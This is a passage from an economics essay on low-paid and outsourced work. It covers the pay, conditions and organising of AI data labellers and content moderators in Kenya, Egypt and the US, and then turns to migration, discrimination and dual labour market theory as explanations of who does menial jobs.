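Flexibility and paid waiting conflict to some extent. If a platform had to pay everyone who logged on, it would have a reason to limit how many people could work on a quiet afternoon, and some who like the present arrangement would be worse off. But at least one of the British drivers wanted Uber to advise drivers which hours to work, to reduce their waiting time. Amazon Flex, which delivers parcels, already has drivers sign up for shifts and pays $18 to $25 an hour, although it too treats them as contractors.

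### The same software on different terms

Working arrangements differ even where the technology is the same, which suggests that technology does not determine them. Uber operates in more than 70 countries, yet drivers in Lebanon told Human Rights Watch that it takes 25 percent of each fare, while researchers at Columbia Business School found that it kept about 42 percent of what American customers paid in 2024. In Chile, the International Labour Organization found that platform couriers earned about $1.24 an hour less than employed couriers and worked about 62 hours a week instead of 45. The two groups may differ in other ways, but couriers can clearly work with or without an employer.

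Older forms of outsourcing vary in the same way. American firms outsourced guards far more often than janitors, although they could hire contractors for either by telephone. The German retailers that stopped employing their own cleaners began doing so long before broadband. Türkiye's ban on public outsourcing brought workers back onto public payrolls, although contractors were no harder to find or supervise than before. These cases show that firms with the same technology can organise the work differently. They can't show how much technology matters relative to law and wages, because there is no consistent set of outsourcing rates for comparing countries.

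Coase noted that governments often treat a purchase differently from the same work done inside a firm, which affects what firms outsource. A sales tax applies only to purchases, so it gives firms a reason to do more themselves. Employment law can have the opposite effect, because a firm that buys a delivery from a self-employed courier doesn't have to provide the minimum wage or sick pay that an employee would get. Cheap matching software makes it practical to buy deliveries one at a time and avoid these costs, but governments decide whether couriers are entitled to these protections. In 2024 New York City raised the minimum for app-based restaurant couriers to $19.56 an hour before tips. The same companies operate in Texas, which guarantees these couriers no minimum.

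## What menial work does AI itself create?

People can do data work from any country with a decent internet connection. AI developers usually buy it through other companies, so the workers are rarely employed by the firm whose product they improve.

Much of the work is showing a model what a right answer looks like. Labellers draw a box around every pedestrian in each video frame to train driverless cars. Raters read two chatbot answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like it. Other raters write good answers, or try to provoke a chatbot into giving dangerous advice so that the developer can fix the fault. Content moderators decide whether flagged posts break a website's rules, and their decisions can later help train an automatic filter.

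People also step in while a system is running, to help or replace the software when it meets a case it can't handle. The sociologist Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, calls this impersonation.

Nobody has a reliable count of these workers, and forecasts of the size of the data-work market differ widely. Tubaro cites a forecast of $17.1 billion by 2030. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, cites another firm's forecast of $10.2 billion by 2034.

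### From Microsoft to a post office card

Microsoft runs the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), a platform where people do tasks such as judging how well a search result fits a query. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed about 700 Egyptians who do small online tasks. More of them had worked on UHRS than on any other platform.

Suppose Microsoft wants to know whether its search engine finds a useful page for "bus to Alexandria". It posts the question on UHRS, its crowdwork platform. An Egyptian worker gets access through a vendor such as Clickworker, which handles registration, payment and support. The worker opens the page, scores it, earns perhaps a few cents and goes on to the next query.

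Microsoft gets the score immediately, but workers can wait more than a month for their pay. One worker told Raymond and colleagues that Clickworker held earnings for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that moving them to a card meant waiting until the start of the next month. Banks had told this worker that they no longer dealt with PayPal, so the only option left was a post office card, which cost 120 Egyptian pounds, or about two hours' pay at the survey's average rate.

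The share of the client's money that reaches the worker is usually secret. The best-known exception is the work that Sama, an outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi, did for OpenAI. Its workers read passages about murder, rape and child sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to recognise such text. In 2023 Time magazine reported that some workers took home as little as $1.32 an hour, a figure repeated in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. According to Time, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home.

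Sama said the price also had to cover supervisors, benefits and equipment, so the difference was not all profit. Still, the bank's contractor in the earlier example passed on $15 of every $16.50 to its cleaners. The gap can be much wider in offshoring because a client in San Francisco compares the contractor's price with what the work would cost at home or in other countries, while the wage depends on what else a worker in Nairobi could earn.

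### When the client leaves

Silva searched public sources and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 companies for data work. Amazon alone appears to use 18. Some of these suppliers get almost half of their revenue from one client, so they depend on that client much more than it depends on them.

In 2023 American workers who rated answers for Google through the contractor Appen won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The following year Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. This doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the pay rise, but it would make other contractors more reluctant to raise pay.

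Sama lost an even larger share of its work in April 2026. Its staff had been labelling video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses under a contract that TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes as one of Sama's most prominent in Nairobi. In February some of them told two Swedish newspapers what the glasses recorded. Meta ended the contract less than two months after the newspapers published this, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, a claim Sama rejected. Sama then gave notice to 1,108 people, according to ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts*. That was roughly a third of its Kenyan workforce.

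Contractors protect themselves against such losses by hiring people for one project at a time. When a contract ends at Sama, the worker may go "on the bench", waiting unpaid for a new contract that may never come. Platforms don't even have to hire people for a project, because they pay only for finished tasks.

Workers can also lose pay when a task takes longer than the client estimated. A worker for Telus, another of Google's contractors, described having five minutes to check each YouTube video for rule-breaking, even if the video lasted three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the worker was paid for five, which would reduce a rate of $14 an hour to $7.

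Clients can pass on risk more easily than responsibility, because their prices and deadlines influence the work. Tubaro argues that outsourcing lets AI companies profit from data workers without managing them or setting their wages, while competition between suppliers pushes pay down. Google and Meta have both denied in court that they employed such workers. *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) recounts how Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued both Sama and Meta in Kenya in May 2022. Kenyan courts have since ruled that Meta can be sued there, according to ITWeb Africa, but this doesn't settle whether it owed the moderators anything.

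### Violent and sexual material

The smart glasses recorded people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details. Labellers had to watch all of this closely enough to describe it. Moderators and raters also see killings, torture and child abuse, because people must label examples of such material to train the filters that block it.

A Kenyan named Asia, who did the human work behind AI sex bots, told 404 Media in *AI Is African Intelligence* that he could no longer be intimate with his wife. He eventually quit. An American rater for Telus said their mental health had suffered badly from videos of people dying and cats being tortured.

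The American rater appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity. The report draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Seventy percent had been asked to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most said they could decline it or move to another project, but 11 percent said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. The Telus rater could also opt out, but thought there might then be no tasks left. In the survey, 62 percent said their employer offered no mental health support.

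None of these surveys included medical examinations, so they can't show how many people the work has made ill. Scale AI, a large American data company, told the news agency AFP that it always warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop whenever they choose and runs an anonymous helpline. But a helpline does little for someone who loses income by stopping, and confidentiality agreements can make workers afraid to discuss what they saw with anyone else.

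### Low pay by whose standards?

Egyptians surveyed by Raymond and colleagues earned an average of $1.22 an hour, while the median American data worker earned $15. The twelvefold difference helps explain why companies send the work abroad, but living costs differ too much for it to show which workers are worse off.

The Egyptians' hourly rate was slightly above Egypt's average wage of about $1.01 an hour. Yet they made only $59 a month from the platforms, less than half of the monthly minimum wage of $147, because they worked on them just 12.3 hours a week. At their hourly rate, a 40-hour week would bring in about $211 a month. Few could count on that many tasks, and nearly half of those who gave a figure had earned less than $30 in the previous month. Their main problem, like that of the outsourced French cleaners, is a lack of paid hours.

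In *Life After Meta* (2026), WageIndicator, which collects pay data around the world, describes a survey it ran with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. The 57 respondents were 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the previous month the men had earned about $202 from their main platform or employer and the women about $169. After adjusting for hours, 72 percent of the men and 94 percent of the women earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum legally applied to them. A larger share of the women reached that level despite earning less per month, which suggests that many of the men were working longer hours. Some men reported 229 paid hours in the month.

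WageIndicator also compared pay with its Living Tariff, the amount a self-employed person needs to live on after paying for costs such as insurance, power and internet access. Two in ten men and no women earned that much. The sample is tiny, and people answered the survey while Sama was laying off staff, which probably made them gloomier about their jobs.

Moderators earned more, at least in the survey reported in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of academics and the African Content Moderators Union. The researchers found 17 companies that supply data work with African labour, mostly to North American and European clients. Those with sites in Africa operated in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. The researchers then questioned 81 workers, nearly all of them moderators. Most had worked for Sama, lived in Kenya and had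 no job at the time. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 had earned $500 a month or less. (Pidoux and colleagues print 42, which leaves out the five who earned less than $100.) Average earnings in Kenya are $590 a month.

| Survey | Who answered | Pay | Local yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and colleagues | About 700 platform workers in Egypt | $1.22 an hour, $59 a month | Average wage $1.01 an hour, minimum wage $147 a month |
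| WageIndicator | 57 data workers in Kenya | $169 a month (women), $202 (men) | Most reached the minimum wage for similar jobs, few the Living Tariff |
| Pidoux and colleagues | 58 workers, mostly former moderators in Kenya | $500 a month or less for 81% | Average earnings $590 a month |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 data workers in the United States | $15 an hour (median) | Lowest-paid tenth of all workers earn $14.56 or less |

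The Americans are badly paid by American standards too. At $15 an hour, a median week of 29 paid hours comes to $435. Two thirds of the workers also spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, usually unpaid. Five unpaid hours of waiting would reduce their hourly pay to less than $13. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance.

Unions or workers' groups helped run three of these surveys and recruited many respondents through their networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Raymond and colleagues had no such partner but also found that most respondents worked out of need and earned little.

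### What improved at Sama

In 2023, Sama invited Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford University, to assess it. Sama initially scored zero out of ten, then promised 24 changes and finished with five points. Fairwork (2025) assessed the company again by interviewing 32 workers and examining its policies, and gave it three points.

In 2023 Fairwork gave points for some promises, but this time it counted only changes that had happened, and it couldn't confirm seven of the 24. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that conditions had become worse, and Fairwork found that some had improved. Sama now paid everyone on time and above the legal minimum, and it had stopped using intrusive screen-monitoring software. Its contracts lasted as long as the projects people worked on, whereas earlier ones had often been shorter. Workers on these fixed-term contracts had sick leave and private health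 insurance, and the company's policy on workplace illness included mental health.

During the second assessment, Sama also agreed to pay employees for compulsory meetings and for time spent correcting work, which some had been doing unpaid. It raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by about 2 percent, to 30,805 shillings ($238). Fairwork considered the new salary less than a living wage because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants.

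Job security had improved least. Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years, and paid no severance when it let a contract lapse. Workers said they put up with bullying and long hours because a manager could decline to renew their contracts. One labeller said that when people complained, managers reminded them how many others wanted the job, a form of pressure Marx described in his account of the "reserve army" of the unemployed.

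Fairwork published its findings months before Sama lost the Meta contract. A contractor can improve its overtime policy on its own, but it can't promise lasting jobs if its largest client may leave at short notice.

### Recruits on WhatsApp

Unlike Sama, some Chinese AI companies that hire Kenyans have no office, legal name or managers who answer researchers' questions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, which summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World. Students hear about the work in WhatsApp groups, apply through an online form and spend up to 12 hours a day sorting short video clips without a contract. The pay arrives by mobile phone and can be as low as 700 shillings ($5.42) a day.

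Middlemen run the groups, so many workers never learn which company they are working for. The middlemen post a daily ranking of everyone's output, and if people miss the target, the whole team can lose the work. Someone who worked 26 days under this system would make about $141, roughly 60 percent of Sama's lowest salary.

These accounts come from a limited number of interviews, and nobody knows how many Kenyans work this way. But they suggest that putting pressure only on well-known contractors may not be enough, because a client who wants to avoid lawsuits and bad scores can buy from anonymous people, who are hard to sue or rate.

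### Why people take these jobs

Of the Egyptians who gave their main reason for working on platforms, 83 percent said they needed the money. Many also liked working from home. Nearly half had another job and used platform work to supplement a wage that didn't cover their bills.

American data workers often value the same thing because of their health or childcare needs. A third of those surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported a disability. One worker had left a job on a campus after catching Covid three times, with worse long-term symptoms each time. Another labelled material at home while her daughter played and napped, because childcare would have cost too much. Many wanted to stay if the pay improved. Such workers may have no other job they can do from home at the hours they need, which makes it hard for them to leave over low pay.

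In poorer countries the work can carry some prestige. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 people in Bangladesh, mostly platform workers, and observed classes at centres that train them. Many people in communities with low incomes and little schooling saw platform work as a respectable technology job and a way up. Naftali Wambalo, a Kenyan with a mathematics degree, told CBS News that he was elated to find work in AI. Recruiters make use of this prestige. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* reports that middlemen look for desperate people in Nairobi's slums and offer them what sounds like a career in technology.

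Data work is therefore menial in only some respects. It needs little formal training and usually pays badly, but its status depends on who is judging. A labeller's neighbours may be impressed by the job even if the client regards the labeller as replaceable.

### Data workers' associations

Former moderators founded the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, according to its co-founder Mathenge in *Data Workers Organizing*. The Data Labelers Association, which has about 1,100 members, asks for better pay, mental health care and an end to the strictest confidentiality agreements. Its leaders say two years of publicity have brought some progress, including contracts of three to six months on new projects at CloudFactory, another contractor.

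Organising is difficult when colleagues never meet and the employer can cut off their access. Egyptian workers told Raymond and colleagues that a group was banned after complaining together about a rate cut. Silva cites media reports that GlobalLogic, which supplied raters for Google's Gemini models, dismissed workers who had complained about pay and conditions. Organising is easier for staff who share a building, such as employees of Covalen, a contractor for Meta in Dublin, who went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and higher wages.

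A union at a single contractor also risks winning a pay rise and then losing the client, as Appen's workers did. Organising across contractors would help, but a client can still move the work to another country.

### Experts who teach models their trade

As models improved, developers needed judgements ordinary raters couldn't give. Someone without legal training can tell whether a chatbot's letter is polite, but not whether it cites the right statute. Companies such as Mercor therefore recruit lawyers, doctors, programmers and bankers. A tax lawyer might invent a difficult case, list the points a good answer must cover, and mark the model's attempts against the list.

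In October 2025 Mercor said it paid its experts more than $85 an hour on average, nearly six times the American median in the survey and about 70 times the Egyptian rate. The difference fits the slaughterhouse example. A lawyer who can earn $100 an hour from clients won't mark chatbot answers for $15, however pleasant the work is, but a student with no other offers may accept a few dollars a day.

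This upper tier weakens one version of the underclass description, in which AI depends on a uniformly poor mass of labellers. It also shows that teaching a machine doesn't have to be low-paid work. But it does not raise the pay of the workers below it. Drawing boxes around cars for five years doesn't qualify a Kenyan labeller to work as a radiologist, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from telling their next employer what they did.

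A degree doesn't guarantee expert pay either. A biologist with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited people for their specialist knowledge and then gave everyone the same tasks, whether or not they had a degree. Independent contractors in the survey earned a median of $20.50 an hour. Experts usually share the insecurity of the lower tier, since most work by the project, without paid leave. A cancelled project is harder on someone who has given up a career for the work than on a surgeon who marks answers at weekends.

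Pidoux and colleagues object to the word "underclass" for another reason, arguing that it undermines workers who want recognition as skilled professionals. The five union officials in the group all have university degrees, and moderating posts requires a knowledge of language and politics that employers seldom reward. The objection is not decisive, because the word does not mean people without abilities, and graduates can belong to a working underclass too.

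### Filming the housework

Chatbot developers could start with the text on the web, but robot makers had no comparable online record of human hands folding laundry, so they now pay people to produce one. In 2025 the Los Angeles Times described workers in Karur, a town in southern India, who repeatedly folded towels with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The data company Objectways employed them and sold the recordings to clients abroad.

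Filming chores for robot makers extends older data work, in which companies paid some people to record their voices and others to transcribe the recordings. It also changes the purpose of the chore. Unlike a hotel, the robot maker is paying for film of someone folding a towel and has no use for the towel itself. The worker may have to repeat a movement because a hand left the frame, even if the towel was folded properly.

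If a company pays only for footage it accepts, the worker bears the cost of these failures. Someone who gets $6 for each accepted hour and has a third of the footage rejected earns $4 for each hour of folding. People who film in their own kitchens also provide the room and the dishes, and give up some of their family's privacy.

### Operators far from the machine

With remote control, people can do even physical work from far away. Rest of World reported in 2025 that employees of Astro Robotics in Manila monitor robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores. The robots do most of the work, but when one drops a can, an operator puts on a headset and moves the robot's arm to pick it up.

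AWU-CWA and TechEquity mention similar arrangements behind Amazon's checkout-free shops, which relied on workers in India, and behind driverless vehicles guided by technicians hundreds of miles away. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its remote assistants were in the Philippines. They respond to queries from the software, such as whether it can safely pass a blocked lane, but don't steer the cars.

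One operator can serve many machines. If 1,000 robots each need two minutes of help an hour, about 34 people working without pauses could provide it. A real centre would need more, because several robots may get stuck at once. Even 60 operators would be far fewer than the number of people needed to stock the shelves by hand.

For menial workers in rich countries, where the jobs are may matter as much as how many there are. A shelf-stacker in Tokyo used to compete only with people who could get to the shop. Once a robot can do most of the job, the part that still needs a person can move to wherever wages are lowest, much as data labelling did. Slow connections and safety rules limit this for now, and the robot still has to be cheap enough to be worth buying.

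### When software does the hiring

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight, but they can't do physical jobs like collecting a parcel. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for these jobs. People set up profiles with their location and hourly rate, and an agent can search the profiles, send instructions and pay for the work.

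The site became famous for its sign-ups, but a profile is only an offer to work and takes a few minutes to create. If 100,000 people registered and agents paid for 500 errands in a month at $30 each, the site could truthfully advertise 100,000 available humans, though they would earn an average of 15 cents each that month. A Wired reporter who offered his services that February earned nothing and found that many of the jobs were publicity for AI start-ups. A count of paid, completed tasks would be a better measure of how much work agents create than sign-ups or one reporter's experience.

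An AI agent that hires someone to run an errand has no money of its own. A person or company sets its goal and budget and is in effect the lead firm, even if they never find out who ran the errand. If the payment fails or the worker gets hurt on the way, the worker has to find out which person or company was behind the job.

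## Who ends up in these jobs, and do they get out?

Contractors in cleaning, catering and security employ about 2 percent of employees in France but 16 percent of immigrant women without a degree, according to Godechot and Lojkine's figures from the French labour force survey. Three in ten of their workers are immigrants, compared with one in ten in other industries. Women make up 61 percent of the workers, even though most of their security guards are men.

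In the United States, 29.9 percent of employed immigrant women had service jobs in 2025, compared with 18.4 percent of native-born women, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Foreign-Born Workers* (2026). In an older, more detailed bureau table, cleaning and groundskeeping employed 9.2 percent of immigrant women and 1.8 percent of native-born women. In Germany, foreign nationals held 16.7 percent of jobs covered by social insurance in June 2025, but 44.5 percent of those in hotels and restaurants and 50.8 percent at temp agencies, according to Sozialpolitik-aktuell's *Wirtschaftszweige mit überdurchschnittlichen Anteilen ausländischer Beschäftigter 2025*.

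Most people in menial jobs are still natives, because natives far outnumber migrants. Judging by the American figures, about three quarters of service workers are native-born. Any explanation of who ends up in these jobs therefore has to cover local school leavers as well as recent migrants.

### Schooling, language and foreign diplomas

Seventy-four percent of the workers at the French contractors never finished high school, twice the share in other industries. Claire, who recruits for a catering firm, told Godechot and Lojkine that a canteen assistant's job attracts up to 600 or 700 applications, because applicants need no qualifications and don't necessarily need to know French. Chefs are much harder to find, since they need a vocational certificate. Her colleague Marc-André said many assistants can't move up because the better kitchen jobs involve reading hygiene instructions.

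Immigrants in the American labour force are also about five times as likely as natives to have left school without a diploma (17.0 percent against 3.2 percent). But even among people whose education ended with high school, immigrants still earned less than natives in 2025 ($851 a week against $995). Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, immigrants earned slightly more. These averages don't adjust for age, region or command of English, so the gap among high school graduates may not come from discrimination.

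Schooling explains much less in Britain, where immigrants are usually better qualified than natives but still more likely to have precarious work. *Foreign born workers more likely to experience precarious work* reports that the Resolution Foundation, a living-standards think tank, found that age, sex and qualifications didn't account for the difference. One likely reason is that employers discount foreign diplomas. Sozialpolitik-aktuell lists unrecognised qualifications among the obstacles for refugees in Germany. A Syrian engineer may wait a long time for a German authority to recognise a degree but can find warehouse work quickly.

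### Discrimination

Experiments give the clearest evidence of discrimination, because researchers can make the applicants alike in everything except race. For *Discrimination in a Low-Wage Labor Market* (2009), Devah Pager, Bruce Bonikowski and Bruce Western sent young men with equivalent, invented CVs to apply in person for entry-level jobs in New York City. White applicants got a callback or an offer 31 percent of the time, Latino applicants 25 percent and Black applicants 15 percent. Discrimination can also affect which menial job people get. Some employers steered Black applicants to a lower job than the advertised one, such as clearing tables instead of serving.

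JustKnowledge, a British research group, found that 17 percent of the workers it surveyed had outsourced jobs. Among people born in Britain, the odds of having one were 1.5 times as high for Asian workers as for white British workers of similar age, sex, region and education. If 17 in 100 white British workers had outsourced jobs, that would mean about 23 or 24 in 100 Asian workers did. Visa rules and poor English don't explain this gap, because people born in Britain don't need a visa and nearly always speak fluent English. Discrimination might explain it, but so might hearing about jobs through friends and relatives, which JustKnowledge didn't measure.

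Among immigrants in Britain, 26 percent of Pakistani workers are in precarious work, compared with 12 percent of white workers, according to the Resolution Foundation's *One-in-six foreign-born workers experience precarious work*. The two groups also differ in schooling, English and their reasons for coming, which weakens the comparison as evidence of discrimination.

Sex mostly affects which menial job people do. Most hotel cleaners are women, while most guards and couriers are men. In JustKnowledge's British survey, men's odds of being in outsourced work were about 1.4 times women's, the reverse of the French pattern. The survey covered all kinds of outsourced jobs, while the French figures cover three industries, two of which hire many women.

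Caste can determine almost directly who does menial work. In 2024, The Hindu published figures from an Indian government programme that had recorded details of some 38,000 people who clean sewers and septic tanks. About 69 percent belonged to the Scheduled Castes, groups once treated as untouchable, which make up roughly a sixth of the population. Families in some of these castes have removed human waste for generations. Lack of schooling can't explain so high a share, because many poorly educated Indians from other castes don't do this work.

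### Visas and the right to leave

A migrant whose visa names one employer can't accept a better offer without risking the right to stay. In the monopsony formula, e, which measures how readily workers leave when pay falls, is then close to zero, and the employer can pay far less than the work is worth.

Until 2011, migrants in the United Arab Emirates generally needed their employer's permission to move to another firm, even after their contract had ended. In *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang compared workers whose contracts expired before and after the government dropped this rule. Those who were free to leave earned about 10 percent more, although many stayed with the same firm. The reform also led firms to recruit fewer new migrants and pay them less.

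People with few rights are also concentrated in jobs that anyone can start quickly. Immigrants without British citizenship are about three times as likely as natives to work in the gig economy, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Precarious prospects* (2025). In March 2025 the British government began pressing delivery platforms to check couriers' identities more strictly. The University of Birmingham's *Research exposes structural exploitation of migrant workers* reports that many migrants with insecure status then lost access to the apps or moved into more exploitative arrangements.

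German figures suggest that legal status is only part of the explanation. In reply to a parliamentary question, the government published the number of employees of each nationality who work as "helpers", the official category for jobs that need little or no training (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschäftigung nach Nationalität seit 2024*, 2026).

| Nationality | Share of employees in helper jobs, October 2024 |
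|---|---|
| Chinese | 11% |
| German | 12% |
| Indian | 20% |
| Turkish | 32% |
| Polish | 42% |
| Syrian | 42% |
| Romanian | 52% |
| Ghanaian | 66% |
| Somali | 69% |

Romanians can change jobs freely because they are EU citizens, yet they are more likely to be helpers than Syrians, most of whom came as refugees. Indians and Chinese need permits but are much less likely to be helpers, largely because Germany admits many of them as graduates or students. So visa rules affect who comes as well as what people can do once they arrive.

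### Too far from better work

Some people may do menial work because there is little else near home. In *Job Displacement and the Duration of Joblessness* (2018), Fredrik Andersson and colleagues followed low-paid Americans who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Those with a larger number of suitable jobs within reach found work sooner, and distance mattered most for Black workers, women and older people.

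An American experiment suggests that where people grow up affects their work more than where they live as adults. In the 1990s the government held a lottery for housing vouchers that families in public housing could use only in neighbourhoods with little poverty. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz (2016) found that the parents earned no more afterwards, but children whose families used the voucher before they turned 13 were earning about 31 percent more in their mid-twenties. The new neighbourhoods weren't always closer to jobs, so the experiment doesn't refute the idea that distance from them matters.

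### Did computers bring the immigrants?

Many of the new service workers came from abroad, whereas in Autor and Dorn's theory local people move into services from routine jobs. In *Computerization and Immigration* (2017), Gaetano Basso, Giovanni Peri and Ahmed Rahman made a similar comparison of American commuting zones between 1980 and 2010. Places whose jobs were more exposed to computers attracted more immigrants, and immigrants with little schooling increasingly specialised in manual services.

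Basso and colleagues found that natives' employment and wages polarized less where immigration was higher. Suppose computers eliminate 100 clerical jobs in a city while restaurants and cleaning firms add 60. Without immigration, former clerks fill all 60. If immigrants take 40, fewer former clerks end up in these jobs, and some train for better office work instead.

In this case, demand for menial jobs came first and migrants followed, contrary to the common belief that the jobs exist because immigrants are willing to do them. Migration probably also increases demand, since households are more likely to hire a cleaner when cleaners are cheap. The benefit to natives depends on whether clerks can move into better jobs.

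### Two labour markets

These explanations leave open why people capable of better jobs don't get them by offering to work for slightly less. Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore proposed an answer in *Internal Labor Markets and Manpower Analysis* (1971). They divided the labour market into a primary sector, whose jobs have good pay, security and prospects of promotion, and a secondary sector, whose jobs have none of these. Entry to the primary sector is rationed, meaning that there are more capable applicants than jobs and offering to work for less doesn't get anyone in.

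A primary employer trains its staff and wants them to stay, so it looks for signs of reliability. Someone who has had five jobs in three years looks like a bad risk, even if every job was temporary. Working in the secondary sector therefore gives people a work history that keeps them there. An employer may also treat race, sex or accent as a sign of reliability, and so shut out a whole group.

In *Birds of Passage* (1979), Piore used the theory to explain migration. Demand for most products rises and falls, and a firm loses money when trained staff and expensive machines stand idle. It therefore hires permanent staff only for the demand it can count on. A warehouse that always needs 80 people and sometimes needs 120 might employ 80 permanently and get the other 40 from an agency. Native workers avoid the agency jobs if they can, because they are insecure and carry little status.

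A firm could raise pay at the bottom, but Piore thought this would cost more than it appears to. If a hotel pays cleaners $15, receptionists $18 and supervisors $22, and raises cleaners to $18, the receptionists will want $21 and the supervisors $25. Recruiting migrants avoids these raises. Many migrants plan to go home after saving for a house or a shop, so they care about the money and judge their status by what people in their own village think of them. But they often stay. Their children judge jobs as other natives do and refuse the ones their parents took, so employers look for new migrants.

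### Testing for two markets

Economists complained that the theory was vague and hard to test, because nobody knew who belonged to which sector. Dickens and Lang (1987), in *A Goodness of Fit Test of Dual Labor Market Theory*, defended a test that they had published two years before. It uses three equations:

Primary wage: ln(w) = XBₚ + eₚ

Secondary wage: ln(w) = XBₛ + eₛ

In the primary sector if: XB + u > 0

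X stands for a worker's characteristics, such as schooling and experience. Bₚ and Bₛ measure how much each characteristic adds to pay in the primary and secondary sectors, and B measures how much it helps a worker get into the primary sector. The terms eₚ, eₛ and u cover everything else, including luck. Dickens and Lang searched for the values that made the wages in their data most probable, without assigning anyone to a sector. Two wage equations fitted clearly better than one. Pay rose with schooling and experience in the primary sector, but neither made much difference in the secondary sector. The results also suggested that Black workers had trouble getting into the primary sector for reasons other than the wage they asked for.

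James Heckman and Joseph Hotz (1986) objected that the method assumed luck follows a bell curve. If the real distribution of pay is lopsided, two bell curves will fit it better than one, even if there is only one labour market.

Dickens and Lang replied by checking how well each model predicted the number of men in each one-dollar band of hourly pay, using a sample of 1,696 male heads of household. The two-sector model's errors were small enough to be due to chance. A single equation failed badly, even though they gave it an extra parameter and allowed random variation in pay to be larger for some workers than for others. The two-sector model also failed with 25-cent bands, because employers prefer round figures such as $10 an hour. They conceded that their evidence of racial barriers was sensitive to their assumptions, and that the two-sector model would probably fail with a larger sample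 too.

Later tests were also favourable. *Distributional assumptions and a test of the dual labor market hypothesis* tried other distributions for the luck terms and still supported two sectors. In another version, Dickens and Lang treated union jobs separately, in case only those had a queue, and still found that Black workers had difficulty entering the rest of the primary sector. But wage data from a single point in time can show two patterns of pay without showing that people are stuck in either.

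In *The Dual U.S. Labor Market Uncovered*, Ahn, Hobijn and Şahin (2023) applied a statistical model to more than 10 million short work histories from 1980 to 2021, grouping people by how often they moved in and out of work. About 55 percent of adults were in a primary group that was almost always employed. Another 14 percent were in a secondary group, whose members changed employment status six times as often as those in the primary group and were ten times as likely to be unemployed. The rest seldom took part in the labour market. The secondary group held 11.9 percent of jobs but accounted for 61 percent of unemployment.

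Ahn and colleagues noted in an earlier presentation that young people, minorities and people with little education were overrepresented in the secondary group. But these characteristics explained only a small part of who belonged to it. This is good evidence that insecurity is concentrated in a minority, but poor evidence about menial work, because the groups are based on job stability. A cleaner who has had the same shift for ten years would probably count as primary, like more than 80 percent of employed people.

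### How many people move up?

Conor D'Arcy and David Finch followed British employees for a decade in *The Great Escape?* (2017). They defined low pay as less than two thirds of the median hourly wage. Only 17 percent of those who were low-paid in 2006 had clearly escaped by 2016, meaning that they stayed above that line in each of the last three years. A quarter had been low-paid throughout, and 48 percent had risen above the line at some point but not stayed there.

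The largest group rose above the low-pay line at times but did not stay above it, so a study that counted anyone who ever earned more as having escaped would make escape look far more common. The decade was unusually bad because it included a deep recession. Since 2016, large increases in the minimum wage have also lifted many British workers over the line without a change of job.

Few cleaners can be promoted, because there are few posts above them. Suppose a contractor has one supervisor for every 20 cleaners and each supervisor stays ten years. A cleaner's average chance of getting the post is then half a percent a year. Most people who move up have to change employer or occupation.

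Immigrants' prospects seem to improve with time. Those who have been in Britain for less than five years are 2.4 times as likely as natives to have precarious work. After five years the ratio is 1.5, and for those who have become citizens it is 1.2. But these figures compare different people at one point in time, and some who did badly will have left the country. Those who became citizens may also have been doing well already.

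People who leave menial jobs don't always move to better ones. The National Domestic Workers Alliance, an American campaign group, surveyed 577 Spanish-speaking domestic workers in February 2026 for its *Domestic Worker Job Loss Report* (2026). Of the 30 percent who had done no paid domestic work in the previous three months, 60 percent had no job at all and 16 percent, or about 28 people, worked in office cleaning, the most common new field. For others, a menial job is a way into work. Felix and Wong (2025), in *Outsourcing, Labor Market Frictions, and Employment*, found that after Brazil legalised outsourcing, guards' jobs shifted from older workers to younger entrants.

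### Do their children do the same work?

Piore expected migrants' children to refuse their parents' jobs, and in the United States they have mostly moved up. In *Intergenerational Mobility of Immigrants in the United States over Two Centuries* (2021), Ran Abramitzky, Leah Boustan and colleagues linked parents to children across more than a century of American records and found that children of poor immigrants from nearly every country rose further than children of equally poor natives. One reason is that immigrant parents settled in places with good opportunities. Another is probably that language barriers or unrecognised diplomas kept some parents from earning what their abilities would normally bring, and their children didn't face those obstacles.

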